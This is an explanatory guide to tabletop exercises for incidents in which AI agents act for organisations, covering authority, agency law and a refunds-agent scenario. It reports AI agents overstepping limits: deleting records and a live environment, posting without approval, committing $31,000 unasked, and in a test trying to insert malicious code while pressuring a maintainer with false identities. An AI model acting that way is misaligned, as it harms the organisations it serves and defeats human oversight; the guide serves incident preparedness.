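# Tabletop exercises for AI agent incidents: wrong authorised decisions and unintended authorisations

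## What a tabletop exercise is, and how an AI agent comes to act for an organisation

A tabletop exercise is a facilitated discussion in which the people who would handle an incident say, step by step, what they would do. Hospitals, banks and IT departments use these exercises to rehearse fires, outages and break-ins without interrupting normal work. In the last few years, some organisations have begun to use them for incidents involving AI.

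An AI agent is a system built on a language model that takes actions through software tools, often over many steps, without a person approving each one. Companies use agents to answer customers, place orders and pay out money. Security teams mostly prepare for outsiders who break into or trick these systems, but an agent can also harm its own organisation without an outsider's involvement. It can make the wrong decision on something its owners authorised it to decide, or take an action that its credentials allow but nobody intended. A team can rehearse both cases in the format it already uses for cyberattacks, but it needs a different scenario.

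### The parts of a tabletop exercise

The organiser starts with an objective, which has to be narrower than a topic like "discuss AI risk". For example, the objective could be to find out who can stop the purchasing agent on a Sunday, and what they need in order to do it. That objective also determines who has to attend.

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) has a tip sheet for organisations of any size that describes four roles in a tabletop exercise. Players respond as they would in their own jobs, though a player can take on a second role to fill a gap. A facilitator presents the situation and moderates. Observers ask questions or lend expertise. Note-takers record what the players say and whether it agrees with the organisation's written plans. If somebody important cannot come, CISA suggests making the absence part of the scenario, for example by saying that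 the head of sales is on a plane and cannot be reached.

The scenario is a short account of a fictional situation. CISA's sample opens with a bank phoning a senior accountant to confirm that $50,000 has gone to a supplier's new offshore account, and to say that a second payment of $150,000 failed for lack of funds. The accountant is the only person authorised to transfer money, and he started neither payment. The players have to say what they would do first.

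After the players have talked for a while, the facilitator gives them a new piece of information, called an inject. It may make the situation more serious or contradict something they had taken as settled. Some injects look harmless at first but later turn out to have been the first sign of trouble.

Between injects, the facilitator's main job is to press for detail. For example, the facilitator guide in *Test your scenario* (2026), an Australian government pack from the National AI Centre, says that if a participant offers to "check the policy", the facilitator should ask which policy, who owns it and where the organisation keeps it. The centre also advises facilitators to withhold the scenario until the day, so that participants react to it as they would to real news, and to open by promising that the session is meant to find faults in systems and will not be used to blame individuals.

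Right after the last inject, the group goes over what happened while everyone still remembers it, a step practitioners often call the hot wash. People say where they got stuck and which decisions had no owner. CISA gives "No one is really in charge of that here" as a common observation at this stage. The organiser then writes the after-action report, which records what the exercise found and gives each correction an owner and a due date. The National AI Centre asks only for up to three governance issues and one to three actions that the organisation could realistically take forward within a few months. CISA wants the lessons to go back into the incident response plan, which sets out who does what in an emergency.

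CISA's list of common mistakes includes turning up without the plan, bringing a contact list with old telephone numbers, and taking too long to name an incident manager. For an incident involving an AI agent, the contact list may well omit the business manager who runs the agent, since security teams usually draw up such lists with servers and networks in mind.

In a tabletop exercise, participants discuss what they would do but don't carry it out. As defined in JAMK's *What is a cyber exercise*, teaching material from a Finnish university of applied sciences, a tabletop "does not involve deploying equipment or other resources", while in a functional exercise staff perform their duties. The US doctrine for emergency exercises has seven types, which CalHospitalPrepare's *What is the difference between a tabletop exercise, a drill* divides into discussion-based and operations-based exercises.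 A live drill in which the on-call engineer revokes an agent's credential is operations-based. The distinction matters when interpreting results, because a tabletop player who says "I would have it switched off in five minutes" is giving an estimate that the exercise hasn't tested.

In a red-team test, specialists instead probe the AI system itself, within a fixed period, to find out how it fails. In 2021 In-Q-Tel, a non-profit investment firm that serves the US intelligence agencies, ran a red-team test on several openly available models for detecting deepfakes, which are videos that AI has fabricated or altered. *Finding Deepfakes* (Brennan, Sutherlin and colleagues, 2025) reports that one model was six times more likely to label a genuine video a fake if it showed an East Asian face than if it showed a White one. In-Q-Tel then built a tabletop exercise around what an intelligence agency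 would do if it learned this about a tool it was already relying on.

### How an agent gets the power to act

A chatbot that only answers questions produces text, and a person decides what to do with it. An agent can also take actions, because somebody has connected the model to other software. *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025), the International Network of Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's account of joint tests by several governments' AI institutes, defines agents by their ability to plan a course of action, use tools and carry out tasks.

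In an invented example, an office manager gives an agent the goal of keeping the printers supplied. A developer has given the agent two tools, one that looks up the stock and one that places orders with a stationery firm. The steps then run roughly as follows.

1. The model receives the goal, along with a written description of each tool.
2. It produces a request to look up the stock. The program around the model carries out the request and returns the answer: two boxes of paper left.
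3. The model produces a second request, for ten boxes.
4. The program sends that order to the stationery firm's system together with a credential, in this case a secret key for the company's account.
5. The firm's system checks that the key is valid and that the account may place such an order. Then it accepts the order.

Step 5 does not depend on what the office manager wanted, because the firm's system has no record of it. The system would treat the same order the same way if a person had typed it.

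So two limits apply to the agent. Its technical permission is what its credentials and tools let it do, which in this example is to buy anything in the catalogue up to £2,000 an order. Its intended authority is what the people entitled to delegate meant it to do or decide, which was to buy paper and toner. The stationery firm's system enforces the £2,000 limit on every order, but the limit to paper and toner may exist only in an email or in the office manager's head.

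If the agent buys forty boxes of paper in the wrong size, it has made a bad decision that it was authorised to make. If it buys a £900 printer because it reasons that a second machine would prevent shortages, it has used a permission that nobody intended to give. Both orders carry a valid credential and look like ordinary purchases in the log. Unintended permissions arise easily when a company gives an agent an account set up for an employee. The employee knew without being told that she should not buy a printer, so nobody put that rule into the account settings.

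### Exercises on AI incidents so far

Few organisations have published exercises on AI incidents in any detail. The best documented come from the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (a partnership between CISA and private companies), In-Q-Tel and the National AI Centre. Some simulate an attack and others an accidental failure.

| Exercise | Date | Length | What goes wrong | Attacker in the scenario? | Source |
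|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-Q-Tel, Deepfake Incident Response | Run at the US National Defense University in September 2023 | Over 90 minutes in that run | An agency has relied on a deepfake detector that performs badly | No: the incident is a weakness in the tool | Brennan and colleagues |
| Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, first exercise | June 2024 | Four hours | A cybersecurity incident hits an AI-enabled system | Yes | CISA |
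| Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, second exercise | Planned for later in 2024 | Not given | A cyber incident, with critical infrastructure firms taking part | Probably | CISA |
| National AI Centre, three scenarios | January 2026 | 60 minutes each | A chatbot misleads customers; a recruitment tool may discriminate; a grant application contains false citations | No | National AI Centre |

The first exercise of the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative brought more than 50 AI experts to a Microsoft office in Reston, Virginia. Participants included OpenAI, Nvidia, Amazon Web Services, the FBI and the National Security Agency. They worked through how their organisations would share information and cooperate. CISA called it the federal government's first such exercise with the private sector. A vice president of the security firm Palo Alto Networks spoke of simulating "the compromise of a critical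 AI system".

For the second exercise, the organisers added companies that build AI into critical infrastructure and had them try out a draft handbook on cooperation. CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series* lists a scenario only for the first exercise, so the second scenario is less certain, but the objectives for both refer throughout to cyber incidents and information sharing. According to CISA, about 150 specialists took part across the two exercises, and the finished handbook is a guide to sharing incident information voluntarily. Because all of this concerns cooperation between organisations, a retailer or an insurer that wants to know whether its own staff could stop its own agent will find little in it to copy.

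The financial sector has also rehearsed attacks in which the AI belongs to the attacker. In July 2024 FS-ISAC (2024), a body through which financial firms share information about threats, invited members to a four-hour exercise in which sanctioned states use deepfakes to defraud banks in the Asia-Pacific region and spread panic. In its October exercise for the Americas, an attacker combines deepfakes with trading algorithms to undermine confidence in the financial system.

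In-Q-Tel's role-play is much closer to a failure without an attacker. Participants join the AI incident response team of a US intelligence agency in one of seven roles, including data scientist, senior analyst, legal and privacy adviser, and deputy director. The exercise opens with an incident report alleging that the agency's deepfake detector is deficient, just after analysts have used it to judge a video with grave consequences. In the injects that follow, an invasion of Taiwan draws closer and the team has less time for checking. In the 2023 run the group decided to pass the intelligence on. It was wrong, and the President's senior adviser (a character in the scenario) rebuked them for it. *AI Incident Response Guidebook*, a set of In-Q-Tel slides (Brennen, 2026), gives the length of the firm's role-plays as 60 minutes. The run that Brennan and colleagues describe took longer, so an organiser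 would do well to allow two hours.

The Australian pack is the easiest to use. A team of three to five people, counting the facilitator, spends ten minutes on the briefing, ten on a first discussion, thirty on injects and ten on agreeing actions. Nobody needs technical knowledge. All three scenarios concern errors and weak oversight in everyday use. As the guide describes them, none has an AI system that spends money or changes records under its own credential. The chatbot gives customers misleading information, but a customer has to act on it before any harm follows. An exercise about an agent has to add steps in which the software itself takes the action.

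### Why a failure without an attacker needs its own scenario

Failures of this kind are common, at least among incidents that reach the press. Brennen reports an analysis of 169 AI incidents from 1988 to 2021 in which 95% were unintentional, meaning that no attacker was involved. Her slides list "unauthorized decisions" among the unintentional failures, alongside discrimination and user error. The analysis relies on public media reports, and companies have reasons to keep successful attacks quiet. It also ends before businesses began to deploy agents built on language models, so it cannot give the proportion for agents today. Even so, an organisation that rehearses only attacks leaves out the kind of failure behind most of the incidents in the analysis.

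The classical sequence of detection, containment and recovery probably still applies to AI incidents, but the content of each step changes, and a tabletop exercise rehearses that content. Two speakers at a May 2026 event on AI incidents, held by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), emphasised what stays the same. In the abstracts printed in NIST's *Speakers, Presenters, Panelists* (2026), Robert Saul of Amazon Web Services called AI incident response the same planning cycle applied to new assets, and Kyriakos Lambros of the security company Zenity wrote that the classical sequence still applies.

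The first change is in how the incident is detected. Security tools look for signs of intrusion, such as a login from an unfamiliar place or known malicious software, and the order for a £900 printer shows none of them. Saul warned that silent drift in a model's behaviour "may not trigger conventional alerting". The first sign is more likely to be a customer's complaint or a bookkeeper's totals that do not match, so the scenario should open with one of these. Opening with a security alert would tell the players that something is wrong, which is the hardest thing for them to work out.

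Containment also works differently than in a break-in, where responders can agree to remove the intruder and whatever the intruder left behind. Here the agent, the account and the credential all belong to the organisation, and other work may depend on them. Lambros argued that containment for agents has to restrict what they are authorised to do instead of isolating segments of the network. For the stationery agent, that would mean narrowing what its key can buy. Saul raised the awkward choice of whether to kill an agent halfway through a task. Both work for companies that sell services in this field, both were speaking about AI systems under attack, and their abstracts contain no measurements. But Lambros's point about authorisation applies even more strongly when nobody has broken into the network.

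Brennen says that finding the cause can take weeks, and recommends that every AI system have a short-term containment plan before deployment that states what to do with the system until the cause is found. Someone has to decide whether to leave the agent running under watch, restrict it or shut it down. That person may work in purchasing or customer service and may never have attended a security exercise.

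Players also tend to suspect their colleagues when there is no attacker to serve as a common opponent. Lisa Pagano-Wallace, an Air Force colonel and co-author with Brennan and colleagues, played the senior analyst in the 2023 exercise. She writes that she set out to have the incident seen as a failure of the tool and not of her intelligence team, which put her at odds with the data scientist, whose tool it was.

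## The difference between a wrong authorised decision and an unintended authorisation

When an AI agent does something harmful, an investigator has to establish whether the agent's credential permitted the action, whether anyone entitled to delegate meant to allow it, and whether the decision was right. The stationery agent made a wrong authorised decision when it ordered forty boxes of paper in the wrong size, because its credential permitted the order and someone entitled to delegate had meant to let it order paper. Its credential also permitted it to buy a £900 printer, but nobody entitled to delegate had meant to allow that, so the authorisation was unintended even if the office needs a printer.

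### Three questions about a single action

The question about the credential is usually the easiest, because the answer is in the access settings. Written instructions to the agent don't change those settings. Huang (2026), in *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why*, describes an investor who was building a software product with a Replit coding agent and wrote his key limits in capital letters. On the ninth day, the agent deleted 1,206 executive records. His instructions had narrowed the agent's intended authority but not its technical permission.

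Only a person entitled to delegate the decision can answer the question about delegation. A developer who leaves an order limit at its default of £2,000 hasn't decided on the company's behalf that software may spend £2,000. Proctor, in *What Are Shadow Decisions in Agentic AI?*, uses the term "configuration as policy" for cases like this, where a setting that technical staff chose for technical reasons becomes company policy without anyone having approved it. Proctor, whose consultancy sells audits of what agents may decide, also describes organisations where every team assumes another team approved the agent's powers. In both situations the answer is no, because nobody entitled to delegate made the choice.

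People can delegate without spelling everything out. An office manager who tells an agent to keep the printers supplied presumably means it to pay the delivery charge, though she never mentioned one. But the task also limits what the agent is authorised to do. In an example from Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker*, a company can let a purchasing agent compare offers without letting it place an order, even if the same account can do both.

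The last question is whether a competent person with the same information would have made the same decision. A sensible order can still end badly, for example if the supplier goes bankrupt before delivery.

| Did the credential permit it? | Did anyone entitled to delegate mean to allow it? | Was the decision right? | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | The agent orders ten boxes of the right paper | Normal work |
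| Yes | Yes | No | It orders forty boxes in the wrong size | **Wrong authorised decision** |
| Yes | No | Yes | It buys a printer that the office needs | **Unintended authorisation**, easy to overlook |
| Yes | No | No | It buys a printer that nobody needs | **Unintended authorisation**, with a visible loss |
| No | Yes | Either | It tries to order paper with an expired key | Access fault: the work stops |
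| No | No | Either | It tries to buy a £3,000 copier, above the £2,000 limit | The limit works and the order fails |

In a third kind of failure, an agent acts even though a system denied it permission. This is a breach of a security control, and the organisation should handle it as one.

The printer that nobody needs is a poor purchase as well as an unauthorised one, but it still belongs under unintended authorisation, because an agent with better judgement about printers would still have a power that nobody gave it. The two problems also have different remedies. After a wrong authorised decision, the agent's owner can change its instructions, add a check, or conclude that occasional mistakes cost less than checking every order. After an unintended authorisation, somebody has to narrow the credential or openly approve the wider power. Proctor considers either legitimate and objects only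 to leaving the power unknown.

### Supposing that the outcome had been good

Most investigations start from a loss, and after a loss almost any action can look unauthorised. One practical test, proposed here rather than taken from a published framework, is to imagine that the same action had turned out well. If people would still object to it, the authority was missing; otherwise, the decision was wrong.

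The office manager would have nothing to complain about if the forty boxes of paper had been the right size and cheap. But if the £900 printer had been a bargain that ended the queues, the finance director might be glad to have it and still not want software to buy equipment without asking.

Proctor comes close to this test. He separates reviewing why the agent was wrong from reviewing why it had the power, and says that in his experience organisations do the first automatically and overlook the second completely. His example is an unnamed airline whose agent rebooked passengers and issued compensation when storms disrupted flights. Staff adjusted the agent eleven times in one season, always to raise customer satisfaction scores. By the end, its powers had roughly tripled, and it was offering upgrades and vouchers at levels the finance department had never approved. The airline noticed only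 because of an odd cost figure in a quarterly review. The passengers were presumably happy, but finance still had grounds to object, so under the test the agent lacked the authority. Proctor gives no documents for the story, so it serves better as an illustration than as evidence.

The test can mislead when the outcome is good. A manager who likes the new printer may say she would have agreed to the purchase, when she is only approving it after the event. A facilitator can get a more useful answer by asking whether she would let the agent buy another one next week without telling her.

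Careless work can also turn out well by luck. Suppose an agent that pays invoices pays one without checking it against the order, and the invoice happens to be genuine. The manager still objects to the missing check, but nobody doubts that the agent was meant to pay invoices. The imagined version therefore has to include sound judgement as well as a good result. If she would still object to an agent that had made every proper check, the problem is the agent's authority.

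### When authority depends on a condition

A serious objection to this distinction is that people often delegate on a condition. A shop might tell its agent to give a refund when the returns policy applies. The agent then refunds a customer the policy does not cover. Read literally, the instruction authorised only refunds under the policy, so the agent exceeded its authority. The same reasoning works for almost any mistake. The office manager wanted suitable paper, and paper in the wrong size is not suitable, so she never authorised that order either. If this is correct, every error exceeds the agent's authority, so there are no wrong authorised decisions.

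A condition is different from the power to judge whether it holds. Suppose a shop's policy covers unworn clothes, and the shop has given the agent the job of deciding whether a particular coat is unworn. The shop has then accepted that the agent will sometimes be wrong, just as it would accept this of a new sales assistant. An assistant who mistakes a worn coat for an unworn one has done her job badly, but she still had the authority to decide.

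Some conditions leave the agent nothing to judge. If the shop caps refunds at £50, an £80 refund exceeds the agent's authority even if it resulted from an arithmetic error. The shop may also have reserved a judgement for someone else. If a supervisor is supposed to confirm that a kettle is faulty, an agent that decides this alone has taken over the supervisor's job, even if it is right. For any conditional instruction, it is therefore necessary to establish whom the organisation meant to decide whether the condition was met.

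It can still be unclear who was meant to judge, because instructions seldom say and two managers may honestly remember the arrangement differently. If they disagree during an exercise, the note-taker should record it, because the agent has been working under that unclear arrangement. Very large errors are also hard to describe as authorised. Few owners would accept that by letting an agent judge refunds they had authorised it to pay £4,000 for a £40 kettle. A mandate can deal with that by setting a fixed cap, above which the agent's judgement no longer matters.

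### Errors within and outside jurisdiction

English courts have struggled with a similar distinction. They traditionally asked whether a public body had made its error inside or outside its jurisdiction, the range of matters it had the power to decide. In an invented example, a tribunal that can set the rent of homes sets too high a rent for a flat. That error is within its jurisdiction, so the decision stands unless somebody can appeal. If the same tribunal sets the rent of a shop, it has acted outside its jurisdiction and the decision has no legal effect. The decision about the flat corresponds to a wrong authorised decision, and the one about the shop to an action without authority.

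*Anisminic v Foreign Compensation Commission*, a House of Lords case reported in 1969, made this distinction much harder to draw. A British company that had lost property in Egypt after the Suez crisis of 1956 claimed a share of the compensation that Egypt later paid. The commission in charge of the money rejected the claim because it read the rules as requiring the company's successor as owner, an Egyptian organisation, to be British as well. An Act of Parliament barred the courts from questioning the commission's determinations. But a majority of the judges held that the commission had misread the rules and had therefore considered a matter it had no right to consider. Its decision was not a determination, so the bar did not protect it.

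On the older view, a body that was entitled to hear a claim but misread a rule in deciding it had made a wrong decision within its powers. After *Anisminic*, the misreading could take it outside its powers. By 1993, in a case about a dismissed university lecturer called Page, the House of Lords was treating errors of law by public bodies as generally having that effect. So for questions of law, the argument that every error exceeds the decision-maker's authority is now largely accepted.

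A version of the distinction survives for other questions. In 2009 the UK Supreme Court heard a case against Croydon council, which had disputed a young asylum seeker's age. The case concerned the duty to accommodate children in need. The court held that whether someone is a child has a right or wrong answer, which judges can decide for themselves if necessary. Whether a child is "in need" calls for judgement, and Parliament had left that judgement to the council. Whether a refund is within the £50 cap is like the question of age, and the condition of the coat is like the question of need.

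In *Anisminic*, the judges could review the commission's error only by classing it as an excess of power, and players in an exercise may also have reasons to prefer one label. A head of customer service whose agent followed a badly written refunds policy might prefer to hear that the IT department gave the agent too much access. So it is better to settle who was meant to decide which questions before anyone knows which department the answers will embarrass.

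### Why a company may have to honour an act it never intended

The law of agency, which covers people who act on behalf of others, recognises two kinds of authority. Actual authority is what the principal (the person or company represented) has given the agent, expressly or by implication. Apparent authority depends on what the principal has led an outsider to believe. If a company's own conduct leads a supplier reasonably to think that an employee may place orders, the company generally has to honour those orders, even if it has privately told her to stop.

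The English case usually cited is *Freeman & Lockyer v Buckhurst Park Properties* (1964). One director of a property company acted as its managing director, though the board had never appointed him. The other directors knew and let him carry on. He hired a firm of architects, and when the company refused to pay them, the Court of Appeal held that it had to. The architects had no reason to look into the company's internal arrangements.

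Intended authority is close to actual authority. Technical permission differs from apparent authority, although an outsider often takes a working account as a sign that the buyer is entitled to buy. If the office manager had written to the stationery firm to say that the account was for paper and toner only, the firm could hardly claim that it reasonably believed the agent was allowed to buy a printer, even if its own system accepted the order.

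Software is not a legal person, so it cannot be an agent in this legal sense. Legislators and tribunals have often reached a similar result by treating what the software does as the act of the business that runs it. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, a model law that nearly every US state has adopted, provides that automated systems can form a contract even if no person knew about or reviewed what they did. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia held Air Canada liable for wrong advice its website chatbot gave a customer about bereavement fares, and rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. It is less settled how courts will treat an AI agent that goes well beyond its instructions, and the answer will vary between countries.

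A finding that nobody authorised the printer therefore concerns the company's internal arrangements and does not get the £900 back. Whoever plays the legal adviser in an exercise needs to know what the company had told the supplier and how long the company has to cancel.

### What the US agencies mean by a control incident

In TechTarget's *It's time to update incident response for the AI era*, the Gartner analyst Craig Porter says the lack of a shared definition of an AI incident is one of three problems his firm consistently sees. He predicts that internal causes, including "misguided AI behavior", will account for at least 80% of unauthorised AI transactions, but that figure combines employees' breaches of policy with agents' actions.

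On 16 October 2026, NIST, the US National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA published ten voluntary practices for incidents in the training and evaluation of advanced agents. According to the National Law Review's summary, they define a control incident as an occurrence in which one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise "explicit or implicit policies, controls, or security measures". The operator must have imposed those measures to define the intended scope of the task or to ensure human oversight. The full term is "SI control incident", where SI stands for super intelligence. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* mentions an executive order that now requires federal agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of AI.

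An action is "uninstructed" if neither the operator nor any adversarial source directed the agent to take it, as The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* also reports. This excludes actions caused by prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that the agent reads, and the actions of a model that somebody has deliberately given a backdoor. The agencies contrast the new term, control incident, with a cybersecurity incident, in which a system or its information is the target. In a control incident, the AI system is the source of the trouble, though one event can be both if an agent breaks into somebody else's system.

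The definition covers an unintended authorisation once the agent has used the surplus permission in a significant way. The word "implicit" extends it to limits that nobody wrote down, such as the office manager's assumption that the agent would buy only paper and toner. The agencies' examples include unauthorised financial transactions and unauthorised messages to outside parties. The definition, as the National Law Review gives it, does not require harm, so an unauthorised action with a good outcome could still qualify, consistent with the good-outcome test. A permission that nobody intended and no agent has yet used is not an incident under this definition, although an audit should still look for it.

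A wrong authorised decision, such as ordering paper in the wrong size, falls outside the definition because the agent has stayed within its task and has not compromised anyone's oversight. NIST plans to update Special Publication 800-61, its main guide to incident response, and MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that the agency is considering two parts. Part A would cover cybersecurity incidents involving AI, and a possible Part B would cover misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions that may cause harm. Part B could cover both wrong authorised decisions and unintended authorisations, but NIST has not committed to writing it.

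The practices are mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, so a retailer that borrows the definition is using it outside its main purpose. Much of the evidence also comes from testing. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute gave advanced agents a cybersecurity challenge and found unauthorised real-world activity in 10 of 122 runs, according to Eurasia Review. In one run, an agent tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and used false identities to press the maintainer to accept it. He refused, and investigators found no resulting harm. The test shows that agents can go beyond their task without an attacker directing them. However, the institute had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off some safeguards, so the figure is not a failure rate for the agents that companies buy.

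The exclusion of prompt injection has drawn criticism from people who sell security products. In Lebanon24's Arabic news report *تحذير أميركي.. ماذا لو خرج الذكاء الاصطناعي عن السيطرة؟*, an expert at the identity-security company BeyondTrust argues that the exclusion is hard to apply because an agent's intent is usually unknown during an incident. The investigator does have an identity, a set of permissions and a record of actions. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a co-founder of the security company Mitiga calls the exclusion a blind spot. He adds that the practices list four layers to monitor but leave out identity, meaning the accounts and tokens through which a deployed agent acts.

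Both companies have an interest in more spending on identity, but their practical point is hard to dispute. The log entry for the £900 printer looks the same whether the agent decided to buy it on its own or followed an instruction hidden in a supplier's web page. Responders who have to classify the event before they act could lose hours.

None of the three questions depends on the cause, which helps in the first hour. A responder can look up what the key permits, call the agent's owner to ask what she meant it to do, and narrow the key, all without knowing whether there was an attacker. The cause matters later, when the team decides whether to search for an intruder and whom to notify. The exercise facilitator should therefore not announce at the start that nobody has attacked the company, since a real team would not know.

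### Three reported incidents

*Meta, AWS Blame Human Error After AI Agents Go Rogue* (Braue, 2026) describes a March 2026 incident at Meta in which an employee posted a technical question on an internal forum and an AI agent posted an answer without waiting for the employee's approval. A second employee followed the answer, which was inaccurate, and this exposed a large quantity of user and company data to engineers who were not authorised to see it. Nobody noticed for nearly two hours. Meta rated the incident SEV1, a high-severity grade, and said it would not have happened if the engineer who followed the answer had known better or made other checks.

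The three questions work only when applied to one action at a time, and Meta's agent took two actions when it wrote a wrong answer and posted it without approval. If Meta meant the agent to draft answers for an employee to approve, the draft was a wrong authorised decision and the posting was an unintended authorisation. The good-outcome test supports this reading, because an employee who expected to approve the post could still object even if the advice had been correct and no data had been exposed. A person who trusted the wrong advice exposed the data, and the missing approval removed a chance to catch the error first.

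An incident at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, is harder to classify. In December 2025 its AI coding assistant, Kiro, responded to a problem in a live environment by deleting the environment to rebuild it. Braue reports that the outage lasted 13 hours and that AWS blamed human error. Human error could fit either category, because a person can be at fault for granting too wide a permission or for delegating a judgement to a tool that was not fit to make it.

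Huang argues that the engineers authorised Kiro to help with coding, but that nobody authorised it to judge whether deleting a live environment was the right repair. If so, this was an unintended authorisation. Huang reasons that people delegate whole tasks in ordinary language, while the software receives permission for single operations, and nobody may have approved the result to which those operations lead. But Huang cites no Amazon document that sets out what Kiro was supposed to do, and engineers do sometimes repair a cloud environment by rebuilding it. If the team had meant Kiro to choose between repairs, including that one, it made a wrong authorised decision. Under the good-outcome test, Kiro lacked the authority to delete the environment if the team's manager would have wanted a person to approve the deletion even if the rebuild had taken one minute and fixed the fault.

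The third incident is the easiest to classify but has the weakest source. CommBox's *An AI Agent Just Spent $31K Without Approval. Here's What That Means* is a software vendor's blog post retelling a New York Times story. A user asked an agent to help secure a meeting at Davos, the World Economic Forum's annual gathering. The agent found suitable people, wrote to them, followed up and negotiated. It then agreed to a $31,000 sponsorship without asking the user.

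Most people would object to learning afterwards that they had agreed to pay $31,000 for a sponsorship, even if it had produced an excellent meeting. CommBox also concludes that the real failure was letting the agent make the decision at all. A request for help with a meeting does not normally include permission to buy a sponsorship. The user's intention is harder to prove here, however, because the request set no budget and listed no acceptable methods, so it could be read as leaving the method to the agent. Huang would describe such a request as closer to a licence than to a task, since it never formally specified the expected outcome.

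CommBox does not report whether the user had to pay. Under the rules on apparent authority, that would depend largely on what the user had led the organisers to believe about the agent. The agent seems to have needed only permission to send messages to agree to a sponsorship, so a spending limit on a payment card would not have stopped it.

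## Rehearsing a wrong decision that the agent was authorised to make

To rehearse a wrong authorised decision, a team needs a scenario in which the agent clearly had the authority to decide. For example, a refunds agent at Pellbrook, an online retailer, misreads a product recall and pays customers who are owed nothing. Pellbrook and its figures are invented, but real companies have dealt with similar mistakes.

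### Real cases of wrong answers within a role

Air Canada's chatbot made the best-documented mistake of this kind. According to the decision of British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot about bereavement fares in November 2022, on the day Moffatt's grandmother died. The chatbot answered that a customer who had already travelled could still claim the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but it linked to a page on which the airline ruled out claims after travel. Moffatt flew, applied for the reduced fare, and argued with the airline until February 2023, when an employee admitted the chatbot had used "misleading words" and said the airline had noted the issue so it could update the chatbot. The tribunal held Air Canada liable and ordered it to pay C$812.02, including C$650.88 in damages. The airline gave the tribunal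 no information about the nature of its chatbot, but answering questions about fares was presumably part of the chatbot's job.

In April 2025 the same thing happened at Cursor, an AI coding tool. Goldman (2025), in *A customer support AI went rogue*, reports that users were logged out when they switched between devices. A support bot called Sam told them by email that this was "expected behavior" under a new login policy, which did not exist. The story spread on Hacker News and Reddit, and some users reportedly cancelled their subscriptions. A co-founder then apologised and said the company was investigating a bug.

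Neither bot could pay anyone. Digital Today, a South Korean technology news site, reports a closer match described by Suja Viswesan, IBM's vice president of software cybersecurity, in which a customer-service agent at an unnamed company ignored the refund policy and approved refunds on its own. Those approvals were wrong authorised decisions only if the company had meant the agent to judge who qualified.

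The errors at Air Canada and Cursor came to light because they hurt customers, who complained. A customer who receives £60 by mistake has little reason to report it, so a retailer that relies on complaints may never learn of this kind of error.

### The retailer, its agent and the recall

The facilitator gives the players these facts at the start:

- Pellbrook sells kitchen appliances online in the UK. Its refunds agent reads customers' requests, decides them, and pays the money back to the card the customer used.
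- Under its mandate, the agent may decide refunds of up to £200 each, including whether an item falls under a recall. The head of customer service owns the agent.
- Pellbrook has sold 8,000 of a £60 stick blender. This morning the product-safety manager recalled one batch of 800, because the blade can come loose, and offered those owners a refund. She emailed all 8,000 customers and asked them to check the batch number under the base.
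- It is now 15:00 on a Tuesday.

The facilitator withholds the cause from the participants. The recall covers only one batch of a blender model, but the notice names the model in its heading and doesn't give the batch number until the third paragraph. The agent has taken the recall to cover every blender of that model, even though customers have been giving their batch numbers in their messages. A competent employee with the same messages would have refused most of the refunds. The mandate expressly leaves this judgement to the agent, so each mistaken refund is a wrong authorised decision.

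From 09:00 the agent pays 90 blender refunds an hour. Finance notices at 15:00, the security lead declares an incident at 15:20, and an engineer stops the agent at 15:40. By then it has made 600 refunds worth £36,000. One in ten was due for some reason, so Pellbrook has paid £32,400 wrongly. By coincidence, all the blender refunds made by 15:00, right and wrong, also total £32,400. The facilitator should know this in advance because players may confuse the two figures. Both exclude the agent's other refunds that day.

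### The five injects

| Time | What the facilitator reads out | Question | A good answer contains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15:00 | A finance assistant reports £32,400 in blender refunds since 09:00. The security tools show no alerts. | Head of customer service: how would you find out whether these payments are right? | A sample of cases to compare with the recall notice, and the name of someone who can do it now |
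| 15:15 | A supervisor has opened ten cases. In nine, the batch number is outside the recall. | Security lead: is this an incident, and who is in charge? | A decision based on the harm, and one named manager |
| 15:25 | The engineer on duty can switch the agent off, lower its £200 limit, or hold its decisions for staff to approve. More than 700 owners of recalled blenders have had no refund yet. | Head of customer service: which do you choose, and what happens to those owners? | An action that stops the wrong payments within minutes, and a way for staff to pay the right people |
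| 16:30 | The final count is 600 refunds, of which 60 were due. A customer complains that staff refused her at 15:50, though the agent had paid her neighbour for an identical blender that morning. | Legal adviser: can Pellbrook reclaim the money, and should it? | A full list of affected customers before any promise, and one rule for people in the same position |
| 17:00 | The finance director says: "I accepted refunds of up to £200 each. I never accepted a total like this in one day." | Managing director: who did accept it, and where is that written down? | A document, or an admission that nobody decided |

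The facilitator keeps to these times even if the players would have acted sooner. The note-taker writes down when the players would have acted and on what information.

### Why the security tools raise no alert

Like the stationery agent's printer order, each refund carried a valid credential and looked normal in the log. The money went to the card that had paid for the blender, and each payment was well under £200. *Agent Incident Response* (2026), a blog post by Kovrr, which sells AI governance software, advises sending such a case to whoever owns the agent and its permissions. Otherwise a security team may spend its first hours looking for an attacker who does not exist. TechTarget reports that Porter, the Gartner analyst, also told his audience that many significant AI risks lie outside what a security operations centre can observe.

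Finance can see the £32,400 in refunds, but the total does not prove an error. Refunding all 800 recalled blenders would cost £48,000, so a finance assistant who knew about the recall could reasonably assume that £32,400 was the cost of carrying it out. Only the batch numbers, which are in the customers' messages, can show whether the refunds were correct. If the head of customer service offers to "check the logs", the facilitator should ask which log contains the batch numbers, since the payment log does not.

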